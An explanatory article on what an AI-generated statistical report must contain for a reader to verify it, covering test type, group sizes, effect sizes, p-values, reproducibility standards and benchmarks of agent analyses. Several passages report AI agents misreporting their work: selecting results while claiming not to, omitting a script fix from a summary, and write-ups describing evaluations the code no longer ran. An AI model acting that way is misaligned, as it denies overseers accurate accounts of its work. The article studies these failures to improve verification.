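# What an AI-generated statistical report must contain for a reader to verify it

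## What does it mean to verify a statistical result?

An AI-generated statistical report describes a data analysis in which an AI system, not a human analyst, chose the statistical test, ran it and wrote up the result. Verifying the result means checking it without having to trust the system that produced it. *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) proposes that, for an outsider to do this, a report must include at least the type of test, the sample sizes, the effect size and the p-value. Readers need some background in statistics and in how AI systems carry out an analysis to use these four elements.

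Scientists had trouble checking one another's computations long before AI systems took part. *Reproducible Research* (Peng and Hicks, 2020) recounts that before the internet, researchers had no practical way to share any but very small datasets, so a skeptic could only repeat a whole study from its published description. In the early 1990s, the idea spread that authors should share their data and code along with the paper. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout wanted colleagues, students and the authors themselves to be able to rerun his laboratory's work. Peng and Hicks suggest defining the practice that followed as "research that can be checked."

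### One comparison and its vocabulary

Suppose that a school teaches reading to 30 pupils with a new program and to 30 others with the old one, then gives all 60 the same test. The new-program group averages 74 points and the old-program group 68. In both groups the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average, is 10 points. The school hands the file of scores to an AI system and asks whether the new program raises reading scores. (The school and its numbers are invented.)

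A hypothesis test compares data with what one would expect under an assumption called the null hypothesis, which here is that the two programs lead to the same average score. The test statistic measures how far the data are from that expectation. For two averages it is usually t, the observed difference divided by its standard error, which is the typical amount such a difference would vary by chance from one sample to the next. The school's difference is 6 points and its standard error is about 2.58, so t is 2.32. The degrees of freedom count the independent pieces of information left for estimating the spread of the scores. There are 58 here, because two averages were computed from the 60 scores. An analyst needs that count to know how unusual a t of 2.32 would be if the null hypothesis were true.

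The p-value measures how unusual a result is. It is the probability of a test statistic at least as far from zero as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. For the school it is 0.024, below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. It does not mean that the programs have a 2.4% chance of being equally good, because the calculation assumes that they are. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, emphasize the other assumptions. One is that nobody picked this analysis out of several because of its p-value, and a reader cannot tell from the 0.024 alone whether that is true.

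An effect size measures how large a difference is, which a p-value does not. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by their pooled standard deviation, roughly the typical spread within a group. For the school, that is 6 divided by 10, or 0.6. Researchers often label 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens (2013) calls these benchmarks arbitrary in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*. A program that reliably lowered suicide rates would matter a great deal even with a d of 0.1.

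A confidence interval gives the range of differences that the same test would not reject. The school's 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 11.2 points, so the data fit a trivial benefit nearly as well as a very large one. The 95% is the share of such intervals that would contain the true difference across many studies with sound assumptions. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, readers make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, though many are still too confident that an interval contains the true value.

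The last term, statistical power, is used when planning a study. It is the probability that the test will reach significance if the true effect has a given size. Power rises with sample size and effect size, and Lakens gives 0.80 as the generally accepted minimum. For two groups of 30, Stoffl and colleagues report a power of 0.478 at a d of 0.5 and 0.86 at a d of 0.8. The school therefore had a good chance of detecting a large effect, but a slightly less than even chance of detecting a medium one.

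### From question to report

An agent is a language model that works in steps, writing and running code and reading the output before it decides what to do next. A run is one complete attempt by an AI system at an analysis task, from question to report. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages that most research agents share. The system breaks the question into tasks, writes and runs code, debugs it when it fails, and then writes up the results. Many systems add a reviewer agent that criticizes the draft. Rasheed and colleagues note that this reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer, so it confirms that the draft is consistent but misses errors made earlier.

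VERITAS, a system built by Stoffl and colleagues, tests hypotheses about medical scans. In one example run, it tested whether patients with dilated cardiomyopathy, a heart disease, pump out a smaller share of the blood in the left ventricle than healthy people do. Three agents, acting as principal investigator, imaging specialist and statistician, planned to compare 30 people per group using Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal spread in the two groups. An image model outlined the ventricle in all 60 people's scans. An agent then wrote a Python script that calculated the share for each person and ran the test in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. If the script had failed, the agent could have revised it, with up to eight attempts per round. The average share was 18.6% for the patients and 61.2% for the healthy group, and the agents returned the verdict "yes."

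Little of this needs to appear in the finished report, but it is lost unless the system saves its artifacts, the files a run produces. VERITAS saves the transcript of the planning discussion, the plan, the code, the execution logs, the statistical results, and the verdict with its reasoning.

A report needs the artifacts from the run that produced it because, as Rasheed and colleagues point out, a language model can make different choices each time it is given the same question. Stoffl and colleagues therefore gave VERITAS each of their 64 hypotheses ten times. If the school asked its question twice, one run might use a t-test and the other a rank-based test.

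### Four things a reader may want to verify

A reader of the school's report could have any of four questions in mind, and they call for very different materials.

| What the reader wants to know | Name of the check | What it requires | In the school's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the numbers agree with one another? | Consistency check | The report alone | A d of 0.6 with 30 pupils per group must go with a p-value of about 0.024 |
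| Did they come from the stated analysis? | Provenance check | The run's files | The saved script ran the stated t-test on all 60 scores |
| Do the same data give them again? | Reproduction | The data and the method | A second analyst gets the same t and p from the same 60 scores |
| Does the claim hold on new data? | Replication | A new study | Other pupils also score higher with the new program |

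A consistency check takes the least work of these. If the school's report gave a p-value of 0.004 beside the same d and group sizes, a reader with a calculator could tell that at least one number was wrong or belonged to a different test. Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, mention two such tools, GRIM and SPRITE, which test whether averages and related summary figures are arithmetically possible for whole-number data. Carefully invented numbers can also be consistent, and Kubota and colleagues add that these tools cannot confirm that anyone collected the data as described.

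Provenance is the recorded link from a reported number back to the data, code and run that produced it. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, explain why a working statistics package does not supply this link. They distinguish the claim in the text, the script the software ran and the verdict it returned. The package reliably produces the verdict from the script, but it doesn't check whether the script matches the claim. If the agent's script had silently dropped five pupils, the package would still have computed a correct p-value for the other 55. Rasheed and colleagues describe a real mismatch from The AI Scientist, an automated research system. Its plan included an evaluation under several settings. After later revisions, the code effectively tested only one, but the write-up still described them all.

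A reader needs the run's files to find such a mismatch. The audit in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) compared a generated report with the source code, parameter values and recorded metrics, and found no substantive mismatch. A reader with only the report could not have made any of these comparisons.

Reproduction means obtaining the reported result again from the same data. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) also requires the same code and conditions of analysis, and calls the rate at which published studies meet this standard surprisingly low. Peng and Hicks would allow the two sets of results to differ only by machine precision. Eigner and colleagues describe a tool that runs one analysis plan independently in Python and R and compares the outputs number by number, to within one part in a million for quantities with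 an exact formula. Agreement establishes that the arithmetic is right for those data and that plan, but not that the plan was the right one. Peng and Hicks also worry that a person can rerun someone's code without looking at the code or the data, and learn very little from doing so.

Researchers define the terms for verification differently. Kubota and colleagues cite a scheme by Freese and Peterson in which "verifiability" means only reproduction, and Peng and Hicks note that some fields swap the meanings of "reproducible" and "replicable".

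Replication tests the same claim on new data, and it is the only one of the four checks that can fail when nobody has made a mistake. If the true effect of the reading program is d = 0.5, a repeat of the school's study, again with 30 pupils per group, would reach significance with a probability of 0.478, so it would miss the real effect more often than not. Larger studies have the same problem to a lesser degree. Greenland and colleagues calculate that two studies with 80% power will both reach significance at most 64% of the time, and that only one will in 32% of cases. The National Academies also warn that a failed replication does not necessarily mean that something is wrong.

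### Verifiable and correct

A result is verifiable if a reader can check it and correct if it is true. Neither property guarantees the other.

If pupils at the school had volunteered for the new program, keen readers might have volunteered more often, and the 6 points could reflect the pupils rather than the teaching. The report's numbers would still be consistent with one another, the saved script would match the description, and a second analyst would get the same p-value. Another school that relied on volunteers might even replicate the difference. This problem is called confounding. *Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong* (Leek and Peng, 2015) lists it, along with poor study design and missing data, as a flaw that a fully reproducible analysis can contain.

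A wrong result is better if people can check it, because someone may find the error. Kubota and colleagues recall the 2010 paper in which the economists Reinhart and Rogoff linked public debt above 90% of national output to sharply lower growth. A later reanalysis traced the main result to a spreadsheet error, the exclusion of available data and an unusual weighting of countries. Correcting these problems substantially weakened the result. Stoffl and colleagues similarly argue that when VERITAS reaches a wrong conclusion, a reader can follow the saved files back to the step that failed.

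The same experiments also produced the opposite case, right answers that nobody could check. Stoffl and colleagues compared VERITAS with simpler setups that used a single language model. On the hardest hypotheses, which required statistical models with several variables, these setups gave the correct yes-or-no verdict up to 92% of the time, but 0% of their runs produced statistics that supported the correct conclusion. There were only five such hypotheses, and all five were true in the reference data, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In the school's case, the equivalent would be a report containing only the sentence "The new program raises reading scores," which might well be true but would give a reader nothing to check.

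Auditability is what a report and its files allow a reader to check. Older definitions tend to concern what the researchers have kept. *Setting the Default to Reproducible* (Stodden, Bailey and colleagues), the record of a 2012 workshop, includes a taxonomy of such terms. In Jessica Minnier's summary of that taxonomy, research is auditable when the researchers have archived sufficient records, including data and software. Rasheed and colleagues also want each key claim linked to the specific evidence for it, and they include the effort an audit takes in their measure of auditability.

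Effort matters because a check that is possible in principle may be too slow to be useful. In 2006 Potti and colleagues published genomic signatures meant to predict how patients would respond to chemotherapy. Peng and Hicks recount that although the underlying data were in a sense available, the statisticians Keith Baggerly, Kevin Coombes and Jing Wang could match the published results only after long forensic work, by deliberately putting errors into their own code. Peng and Hicks estimate that properly linked data and code might have brought the first public criticism forward by a few months. The retraction came years after that criticism.

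## Why does verifiability matter when an automated system does the analysis?

Many researchers already use agents to analyze data. In February and March 2026, Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). Of these, 81% had used generative AI in their research, and 20% used a coding agent, such as Anthropic's own Claude Code, more than once a week. Among economists, 39% used a coding agent that often, compared with 25% of political scientists and 4% of education researchers. Lyttelton and his coauthors had recruited the respondents for a study that offered access to Claude, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

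Human analysts also make mistakes, and many of their papers are hard to check. Anyone who asks more of AI reports therefore has to explain why readers of those reports are worse off than readers of human ones.

### Nobody to ask

A reader who doubts a colleague's result can ask why she left out some patients or preferred one test to another. If an AI agent did the analysis, the person whose name is on the report may not know the answer.

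*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on public data from an earlier study of 7,802 eyes with macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. In Chat mode the model did not run scripts autonomously, in Code mode it wrote and ran R or Python, and in Cowork mode it also chose its own programming language and strategy. The researchers asked it to propose research questions, to plan and carry out an analysis from a stated aim, and to carry out a plan they had written. The model attempted each task three times in each mode, for 27 runs in all. Of the 18 runs that involved an analysis, 17 finished, and the researchers compared those 17 with the original study's R script.

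When the model wrote its own plan, all six Chat and Code runs analyzed 5,794 eyes for the first outcome, although the original study had 5,978. The scripts left out eyes that lay exactly on an eligibility boundary. A human analyst who had written the script could explain or correct the exclusion, but a user who had never read the script would not know that 184 eyes were missing.

Users often do not check an AI system's work closely. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 527 researchers' accounts of one occasion on which they had used AI for programming. Of these researchers, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person, though some may have done more than they wrote down. Their confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the checks they described. It depended more on how much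 they trusted the tool and themselves, so a reader who asks the person responsible for a report whether it was checked may get a confident answer even if little checking was done.

The reader could ask the model whether its analysis is correct, but the answer is more generated text that also needs checking. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked five models whether finished pieces of software were correct. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Those were programming tasks, and a model might judge a t-test more easily than a change to a large program.

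### More reports than people who can redo them

Analyses used to take so long that the number of analysts limited the number of reports. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had 160 agents analyze data on four disputed questions, such as whether coffee affects health. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one, which took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. A hundred such reports would cost about $168, but if a statistician needed one working day to redo each, checking them all would take about five months.

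The survey of social scientists shows an early sign of this growth. Over six months, users of coding agents posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but did not submit more papers to journals. Lyttelton and his coauthors warn that early adopters may already have been more productive. If agents did cause part of the difference, most of the extra papers have not yet been peer reviewed.

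AI can also do some of the checking. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), AI systems tried alternative analyses on 579 findings that they had fully reproduced, and marked 55 for expert attention. A coauthor with medical expertise examined ten of these closely. In two, the alternative was probably less defensible than the original choice, and in seven others it only slightly qualified the original paper's conclusions. Experts still had to decide which objections mattered, but they had 55 findings to consider instead of 579. Such screening works only if the AI can get the data and work out what the original analysts did.

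### Fluent text and wrong results

Clear writing may once have been weak evidence of careful work, because a person who could explain an analysis well had probably understood it. A language model can write equally well about sound and unsound analyses. In the ophthalmology study, a clinician rated 8 of the 17 written summaries fully satisfactory, 7 as having minor issues and 2 as having notable deficiencies. One of those two recommended a drug as superior on an outcome where the original study had found no difference between drugs. The other reported that patients with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time, and called this paradoxical with no suggestion that it might be wrong. The script behind that summary had split the patients' records into too many rows. This error also raised the concordance, a measure of how well a model ranks patients, from 0.749 to 0.867,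 which a reader would have taken as a sign of a better model.

Expert readers do not reliably solve this problem. Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave their agents opposing beliefs about each question, and the agents tended to reach opposing conclusions from the same data. An AI reviewer still passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). Three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics read each of 40 analyses, in summaries about as detailed as a typical publication, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. The reviewers had not necessarily missed any serious errors, since many of the choices were defensible. But a reader who saw only one of the reports would not have known that an equally credible one reached the opposite conclusion.

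Several tests in 2026 measured how often AI systems get the statistics themselves wrong. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the largest, P-Bench, which is built from 425 hypothesis tests in economics, biology and medicine. An agent receives a question and a dataset, writes and runs R code, and returns a p-value and a decision on whether to reject the null hypothesis. *Fisher-R1* reports one score for the decision alone and another that also requires a p-value close to that of an expert-checked reference analysis. If the correct p-value were the school's 0.024, any answer between about 0.006 and 0.05 would pass.

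| Model | Easy tasks: right decision | Easy tasks: p-value also close | Hard tasks: right decision | Hard tasks: p-value also close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Fisher-R1-14B, a small model trained for this work | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

Random guessing would get half of the decisions right. Some of the p-values that failed may have come from reasonable alternative methods, since more than one test can suit a question. Others came from clear errors of judgment. In one task, GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values in tumor data but still ran a linear regression, and it reported a highly significant association that those few points had produced. A rank-based test, which extreme values affect much less, found none. Miao, Mu and colleagues also reviewed the 213 tasks that a smaller version of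 Fisher-R1 had failed, and found none in which the model had chosen the right sample, method and settings but miscalculated the p-value. The mistakes were mostly in those choices, which a reader cannot see from a p-value.

Staudt (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Statistical Software?*, gave seven models a single task in a prompt containing the data, which was to test whether riding a kick scooter is associated with knee pain in 134 schoolchildren. Three were leading commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and four were smaller models (Apertus 8b, Phi 4, Qwen 3.5 9b and Llama 4 Scout). All seven correctly chose the chi-squared test, but the four smaller models got the number of children wrong. The three commercial models reported a p-value of 0.07, while R and Python gave 0.12. Staudt left setups in which models work directly with statistical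 software to future research.

Staudt counts that difference against the models, which seems a little harsh. The value 0.07 is correct without Yates' correction, an adjustment for small tables that R and Python apply by default, and neither result is significant at the 0.05 level. Still, a reader who reran the test in R would get a different number and would have to guess why unless the report mentioned the correction.

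Models do much better when they can run code. Dotter and Shao (2026), in *Trusting your LLM*, gave models 35 tasks based on data from the American Community Survey, a large US household survey. Without data or code, the models made large errors. Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), in a summary with the same title, report that the models got 75% to 92% of the descriptive tasks right when they could write and run Python on the data. With code, ChatGPT 5.1 got all of the causal tasks right, but not all of the population estimates. However, running code does not help a model choose what to run. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *StatABench*, gave nine models, most of them now outdated, 35 statistical functions. All nine did worse on practical questions that required the functions than on questions about fundamentals.

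Newer models still make errors of judgment. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, and let them run Python. In 110 of the datasets, nothing predicted the returns. In 34% of these, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly reported that a forecast would beat the historical average. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 16% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%. A conventional test made the corresponding mistake in 8%.

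Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agents to report success only if the evidence passed a 5% significance test that allowed for everything they had tried. False alarms fell to between 0% and 3%, but the agents also missed more real signals. The share of the strongest signals found fell from 74% to 45% for Opus 5.5 and from 59% to 6% for Sol. The same model can therefore apply very different standards of evidence to the same data, depending on a sentence that the reader of the report may never see.

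### The model's account and its computation

A report can also fail to describe what the agent did. In the ophthalmology study, the figures in the text matched the execution logs in nearly all runs, but the code did not always follow the plan. In that plan, the researchers told the model to leave the number of injections out of a regression formula and explained why. Every run that set up the data as the plan described still included the number of injections. In several of these runs, the estimated effect of initial vision was about 1.22 to 1.26, compared with 1.43 in the original study. In another run, the script crashed and the model fixed and reran it, but the summary gave the new results without mentioning the change.

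The quality of the plan also did not predict the quality of the code. The two best plans led to two of the worst analyses, and the vaguest plan led to the most accurate selection of eyes. With so few runs this could be chance, but *BIABench* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different kind of task, the analysis of biological images. Across runs by six agents, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, process scores and result scores had a correlation of only 0.29.

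Agents can also misdescribe how they arrived at an analysis. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) report in *Inference After Coding Agents* that recent agents sometimes "strongly select results, while claiming they do not." This can happen without intent to deceive, because the model produces its description and its code separately.

### Errors that repeat

Running an agent again can catch errors that appear in some runs but not others. In *BIABench*, the scores of three attempts at the same task differed by more than 0.2 in 40% of agent-task pairs, so a second run would often have revealed a problem.

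Comparing repeated runs does not catch errors that the model makes every time. The six ophthalmology runs that lost the same 184 eyes were independent sessions, so comparing them would have shown perfect agreement on the wrong number. The error hardly changed the main estimate in the five runs that produced a comparable one. P-Bench gives an idea of how common persistent errors are. GPT-5.4 met the stricter standard on 30.5% of hard tasks in a single try and on 39.2% in at least one of three tries, so it failed all three tries on most of the tasks. If every task had the same chance of success and the tries were independent, the model would have succeeded at least once on about 66%.

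Switching to another model helps less than it would if models failed independently. Cuadron and Gupta had ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, work through 280 chains of 20 programming requests. On the first attempt, all ten failed on 16% of the chains, or about 45. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In Staudt's test, the three strongest models, each from a different company, all left out the same correction.

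It is still unclear whether AI analysts are more alike than human ones. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), human analysts' conclusions varied more than agents' did. But *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared twenty agent runs with 73 human research teams that had studied immigration and support for social policy. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used about as wide a range of methods as the humans, and Claude Code used a wider range.

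### The case against special requirements

One objection is that AI analyses are already easier to check than human ones. An agent can record every command it runs, while human analysts rarely record every model they try. Miao, Pritchard and Zou logged every step their agents took, so they could trace how the agents' conclusions diverged, which is usually impossible in studies of human teams. Gunsilius and colleagues also restart an agent on parts of the data to see whether it would choose the same analysis again, but a human analyst can't be reset this way.

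This is an advantage only if someone saves the records and gives them to the reader. Even then, there may be too many to read through. The 160 agents in the study by Miao, Pritchard and Zou fitted 16,000 models between them, so a reader needs a way to get from a number in a report to the few lines that produced it.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's agent for analyzing product experiments. The language model chooses the procedures, but ordinary code computes every number in the tables and figures. The system does not issue a report until each table and figure points to a file from an analysis tool. When the same agent answered questions on a forum without this requirement, its answers were noticeably less accurate. The agent is a good example of how checkable AI work can be, but its reports are checkable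 because its builders added this requirement.

Another objection is that human papers would fail the same test. The ophthalmology researchers found faults in the human analysis they used as their standard. Its regression did not account for the similarity between a patient's two eyes, and several variables violated an assumption of the method. Human conclusions do not always follow from the numbers either. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* notes that test results explained only about a third of the variation in the 73 human teams' written conclusions.

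It would be odd to reject an AI report for lacking something that journals do not ask of people, but that is a better argument for raising the standard for human papers than for lowering it for AI reports. The researchers could find the faults in the ophthalmology analysis because its data and script were public. An agent's script and log already exist as files when the run ends, so an AI report can meet the higher standard with less work.

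The last objection is that the errors will soon disappear. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39% of the chains and the newer Opus 5.5 completed 67%. Training on statistical tasks raised a small model's score on the hard P-Bench tasks from 13.2% to 30.6% by the stricter standard. A better instruction can fix some failures. None of the 27 original ophthalmology runs tested the assumptions of its regression, but when the researchers later asked for such tests, the model did them in 17 of 18 runs.

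### If accuracy keeps rising

If 99% of AI analyses were correct, the argument from fluent text would be much weaker, because a reader who believed every report would seldom be misled. But 100 of every 10,000 reports would still be wrong, and they would read like the others. That risk might be acceptable for a decision about one school's reading program, but probably not for a decision about a drug.

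Repeating an analysis might become an even weaker check as models improve. Cuadron and Gupta found that stronger models solve more of the same problems, not different ones. If statistical analysis follows this pattern, the remaining errors will be ones that most models share, and a second run will tend to repeat them.

More accurate agents would do little about the lack of an analyst to question or the shortage of people to redo the work. They would probably make the shortage worse, because more people would use them. The gap between what an agent computes and what it writes could narrow as models improve, but Gunsilius and colleagues still found agents from 2026 making false claims about selection.

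Someone would also have to establish that the figure was 99%. The ophthalmology study, P-Bench, Staudt, and Dotter and Shao could all count errors because they had a reference analysis to compare with. A researcher with a new question and new data has none. The only way to learn how often agents are right on such questions is to check some of their reports, which is possible only if the reports are verifiable.

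## Which elements must a report contain?

Stoffl and colleagues name "four core statistical outputs required for independent verification": the type of test, the size of each group, the effect size and the p-value. They use this list to score AI systems, by counting the runs that report all four, and do not propose it as a standard for authors. Medicine and psychology already have longer lists for human authors.

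### What each element is for

The report should name the type of test so that a reader knows which calculation to repeat. An analyst could compare the two reading groups with Welch's t-test, a rank-based test, or Student's t-test, which assumes that both groups have the same spread. The p-value can depend on the choice. The report should also state whether the test was two-sided, meaning that it counted differences in either direction. A one-sided test of the school's scores would give a p-value of about 0.012 instead of 0.024.

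The group sizes let a reader check whether anyone is missing from the analysis. If the school's report gave group sizes of 30 and 25, a reader who knew that 60 pupils took the test could ask about the other five. The report must give both sizes, not just the total, because the split affects the p-value. If 50 pupils had used the new program and 10 the old one, the same 6-point difference and 10-point spread would give a p-value of about 0.09.

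A report must name the type of effect size it gives, because the number alone doesn't show how large the difference is. Two of the effects in the VERITAS paper are about 0.71. One is a rank-biserial correlation, which runs from -1 to 1, and indicates a very large difference in tumor volume between two groups. The other is a hazard ratio, which compares rates of death over time, and means that one group's rate was about 29% lower. As a Cohen's d, 0.71 would be a medium-to-large difference between two averages.

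In a simple comparison of two averages, the other three elements determine the p-value, so a reader can check whether all four agree.

### A confidence interval and power

The same paper gives a longer list in one of its six criteria for an auditable analysis. This criterion, "reporting completeness," requires the size of each group, an effect size with a confidence interval, a p-value and the statistical power. It leaves out the type of test because another criterion requires a test that suits the hypothesis. The other four criteria require the right patients, the right variables, correct coding of survival times and an analysis that matches the plan.

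VERITAS's statistician agent has to report an interval, and an automatic check confirms that the interval contains the effect size. But a run that left out the interval would still count as complete under the four-element minimum.

In the heart disease example, a fuller report lets a reader find an error that the four elements alone would not reveal. Besides those elements, the output gives each group's average and standard deviation, a difference of -42.6 percentage points with a 95% interval from -46.1 to -39.1, a t of -23.83 and 49.6 degrees of freedom. These figures nearly all agree, but the interval is slightly too narrow, since Welch's method would give about -46.2 to -39.0. The printed interval is consistent with multiplying the standard error by 1.96, the usual figure for very large samples, instead of the 2.01 that applies here. The error does not change the conclusion.

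Power is a less useful addition. It depends on the smallest effect that the researchers would consider meaningful, so a power figure means little unless the report states that effect. Stoffl and colleagues tried three versions of this threshold on the same data, which covered 64 hypotheses. With a threshold of d = 0.2 for differences between groups and 0.2 for correlations, 14 hypotheses counted as refuted and 13 as underpowered, meaning that the study was too small to tell. With 0.5 for group differences and 0.3 for correlations, the counts were 19 and 8, and with 0.8 and 0.4 they were 23 and 4.

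For a simple test, a reader who knows the group sizes and the smallest effect of interest can calculate the power even if the report omits it. The interval is more important to report, especially when the result is not significant. If the school's interval had run from -1 to 1 points, a reader could have concluded that the new program made almost no difference. With an interval from -5 to 12, the reader could not have told whether it made a difference.

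### Standards for human authors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations that many medical journals follow. Its *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal* requires authors to describe their methods in enough detail for "a knowledgeable reader with access to the original data" to verify the results. Unlike an older version, the current one adds that the reader should be able to judge whether the methods were appropriate. Authors should also give confidence intervals or a similar measure of uncertainty when possible, name their software and its version, and separate planned analyses from exploratory ones.

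The ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) are written for a reader who has the data, so they cover methods in detail but give little guidance on which numbers to print. A reader of an AI-generated report may have only the report. For clinical trials, the *Recommendations* also require a statement on whether the authors will share patients' data, but "not available" is an acceptable answer.

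The American Psychological Association (APA) is more specific about numbers. It first issued reporting standards in 2008, and Appelbaum, Cooper and colleagues recommended a new version in *Journal Article Reporting Standards for Quantitative Research in Psychology* after reviewing ten years of experience with them. The general checklist in APA's *Journal Article Reporting Standards* (2020) requires the results of every test conducted, with exact p-values and the "minimally sufficient set of statistics" needed to construct the test, such as degrees of freedom. It also requires effect sizes with intervals when possible, and the number of cases, average and standard deviation for each group. Of the human standards, this checklist is the closest to the idea behind the four elements, but it is longer. It has no item on sharing data or code.

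Two other medical standards fill some of the gaps. The SAMPL guidelines, which Thomas Lang and Douglas Altman wrote for biomedical journals in 2013, add to the ICMJE's principle by asking authors to give enough detail for other researchers to include the results in later analyses. This usually means reporting the underlying averages, spreads and counts. CONSORT 2025, the current checklist for randomized trials, requires authors to say how many people they analyzed in each group, how many they lost or excluded and why, and where others can get the data and the statistical code.

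| | Four elements | VERITAS reporting completeness | ICMJE | APA | SAMPL | CONSORT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of test | Yes | Separate criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size of each group | Yes | Yes | Counts behind percentages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test statistic and degrees of freedom | No | No | No | Yes | For some analyses | No |
| Effect size | Yes | Yes | Yes | When possible | Yes | Yes |
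| Confidence interval | No | Yes | Or similar, when possible | When possible | For main results | Or similar |
| Exact p-value | A p-value | A p-value | No | If a test was used | If authors give one | No |
| Exclusions | No | No | Criteria | Criteria and numbers | Outliers and missing data | Numbers and reasons |
| Software | No | No | With version | For complex analyses | Yes | No |
| Data and code | No | No | Data-sharing statement, for trials | No | No | Where to get them |

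The Analysis Results Standard, released by the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC) in 2024, is not in the table because it governs how results are formatted, not which results to report. Most trial reports give a p-value only as text in a table. The standard stores it as a separate, machine-readable record linked to the analysis, the group of patients and the statistical method. If an agent saved its results this way, a program could find the school's 0.024 and the test it came from without interpreting any prose.

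### Omissions that matter for checking

A careful reader can work out some details that a report omits. For example, a Student's t-test on the school's two groups of 30 pupils should have 58 degrees of freedom. Reporting that number is still useful because it lets the reader check the sample size. A reader who saw 53 instead would know that the test used only 55 pupils, even if the text still said 60.

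A missing account of exclusions is much worse, because a reader cannot work out the exclusions from the other numbers. In the ophthalmology study, the runs that lost 184 eyes could have reported all four elements correctly for the remaining eyes. To notice the loss, a reader would have needed the number of eligible eyes or the exact rule for leaving eyes out. The APA checklist requires authors to give their exclusion criteria and the number of participants in each group at each stage.

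The four elements also leave out the other variables in a statistical model, and these can reverse a conclusion. One VERITAS hypothesis was that brain tumors without a mutation in the IDH gene have a larger contrast-enhancing region, the part that lights up on a scan after a dye injection. The reference analysis found a difference with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁸. In four runs, the agents chose a regression that adjusted for tumor grade, got a p-value of 0.593 and concluded that the hypothesis was wrong. Tumors without the mutation are mostly of the highest grade, and these enhance the most, so comparing tumors of the same grade removed most of the difference the agents were looking for.

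A report on one of these runs could include "linear regression," both group sizes, a coefficient of -0.137 and a p-value of 0.593, and seem complete. A specialist would see the problem only if the report also listed grade among the model's variables. The APA checklist would require this because it calls for details of the models and of which adjusted analyses the authors had planned.

Software and settings matter when a method has more than one common version, such as the chi-squared test in the kick-scooter example, which can be run with or without Yates' correction. The software's version number helps because defaults can change, but stating whether the test used the correction would help more.

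Data and code are the largest omission, because nobody can reproduce a result without the data. They are not really elements of a report, though. A hospital may be unable to release its patients' records, and then most readers can check only the numbers and descriptions in the report.

The best three items to add to the minimum would be a confidence interval, an account of exclusions, and the full model, including any corrections. Each lets a reader catch errors that the four elements can hide, and an agent already has all three when it finishes an analysis.

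### The dispute over the p-value

The p-value is the most controversial of the four elements. In 2016 the American Statistical Association published a statement warning against common misreadings of the p-value and against basing scientific conclusions only on whether it passes a threshold. A 2019 editorial in the association's journal *The American Statistician* went further and urged researchers to stop using the phrase "statistically significant". The editorial was not official policy, and in 2021 a task force appointed by the association's president defended the proper use of p-values and significance tests.

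Many critics of p-values prefer an estimate with an interval. A school learns more from "The new program added 6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.2" than from "p = 0.024," because the first gives the likely benefit and how uncertain it is. However, one psychology journal banned intervals along with p-values.

VERITAS uses p-values in a way the critics dislike. Stoffl and colleagues cite the 2019 editorial, but their system labels a hypothesis "supported" whenever the p-value is below 0.05 and the difference goes in the predicted direction. A p-value of 0.049 would get the label and 0.051 would not, although the evidence would be almost the same. The system is more careful with results above the threshold, which it calls "refuted" only if the study had at least 80% power.

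Printing the p-value helps a reader check the other figures, even though for a t-test it adds no information about the pupils, since the reader can calculate it from the interval and the group sizes. If an agent copied one figure from the wrong table or made one up, the p-value would probably no longer match the rest.

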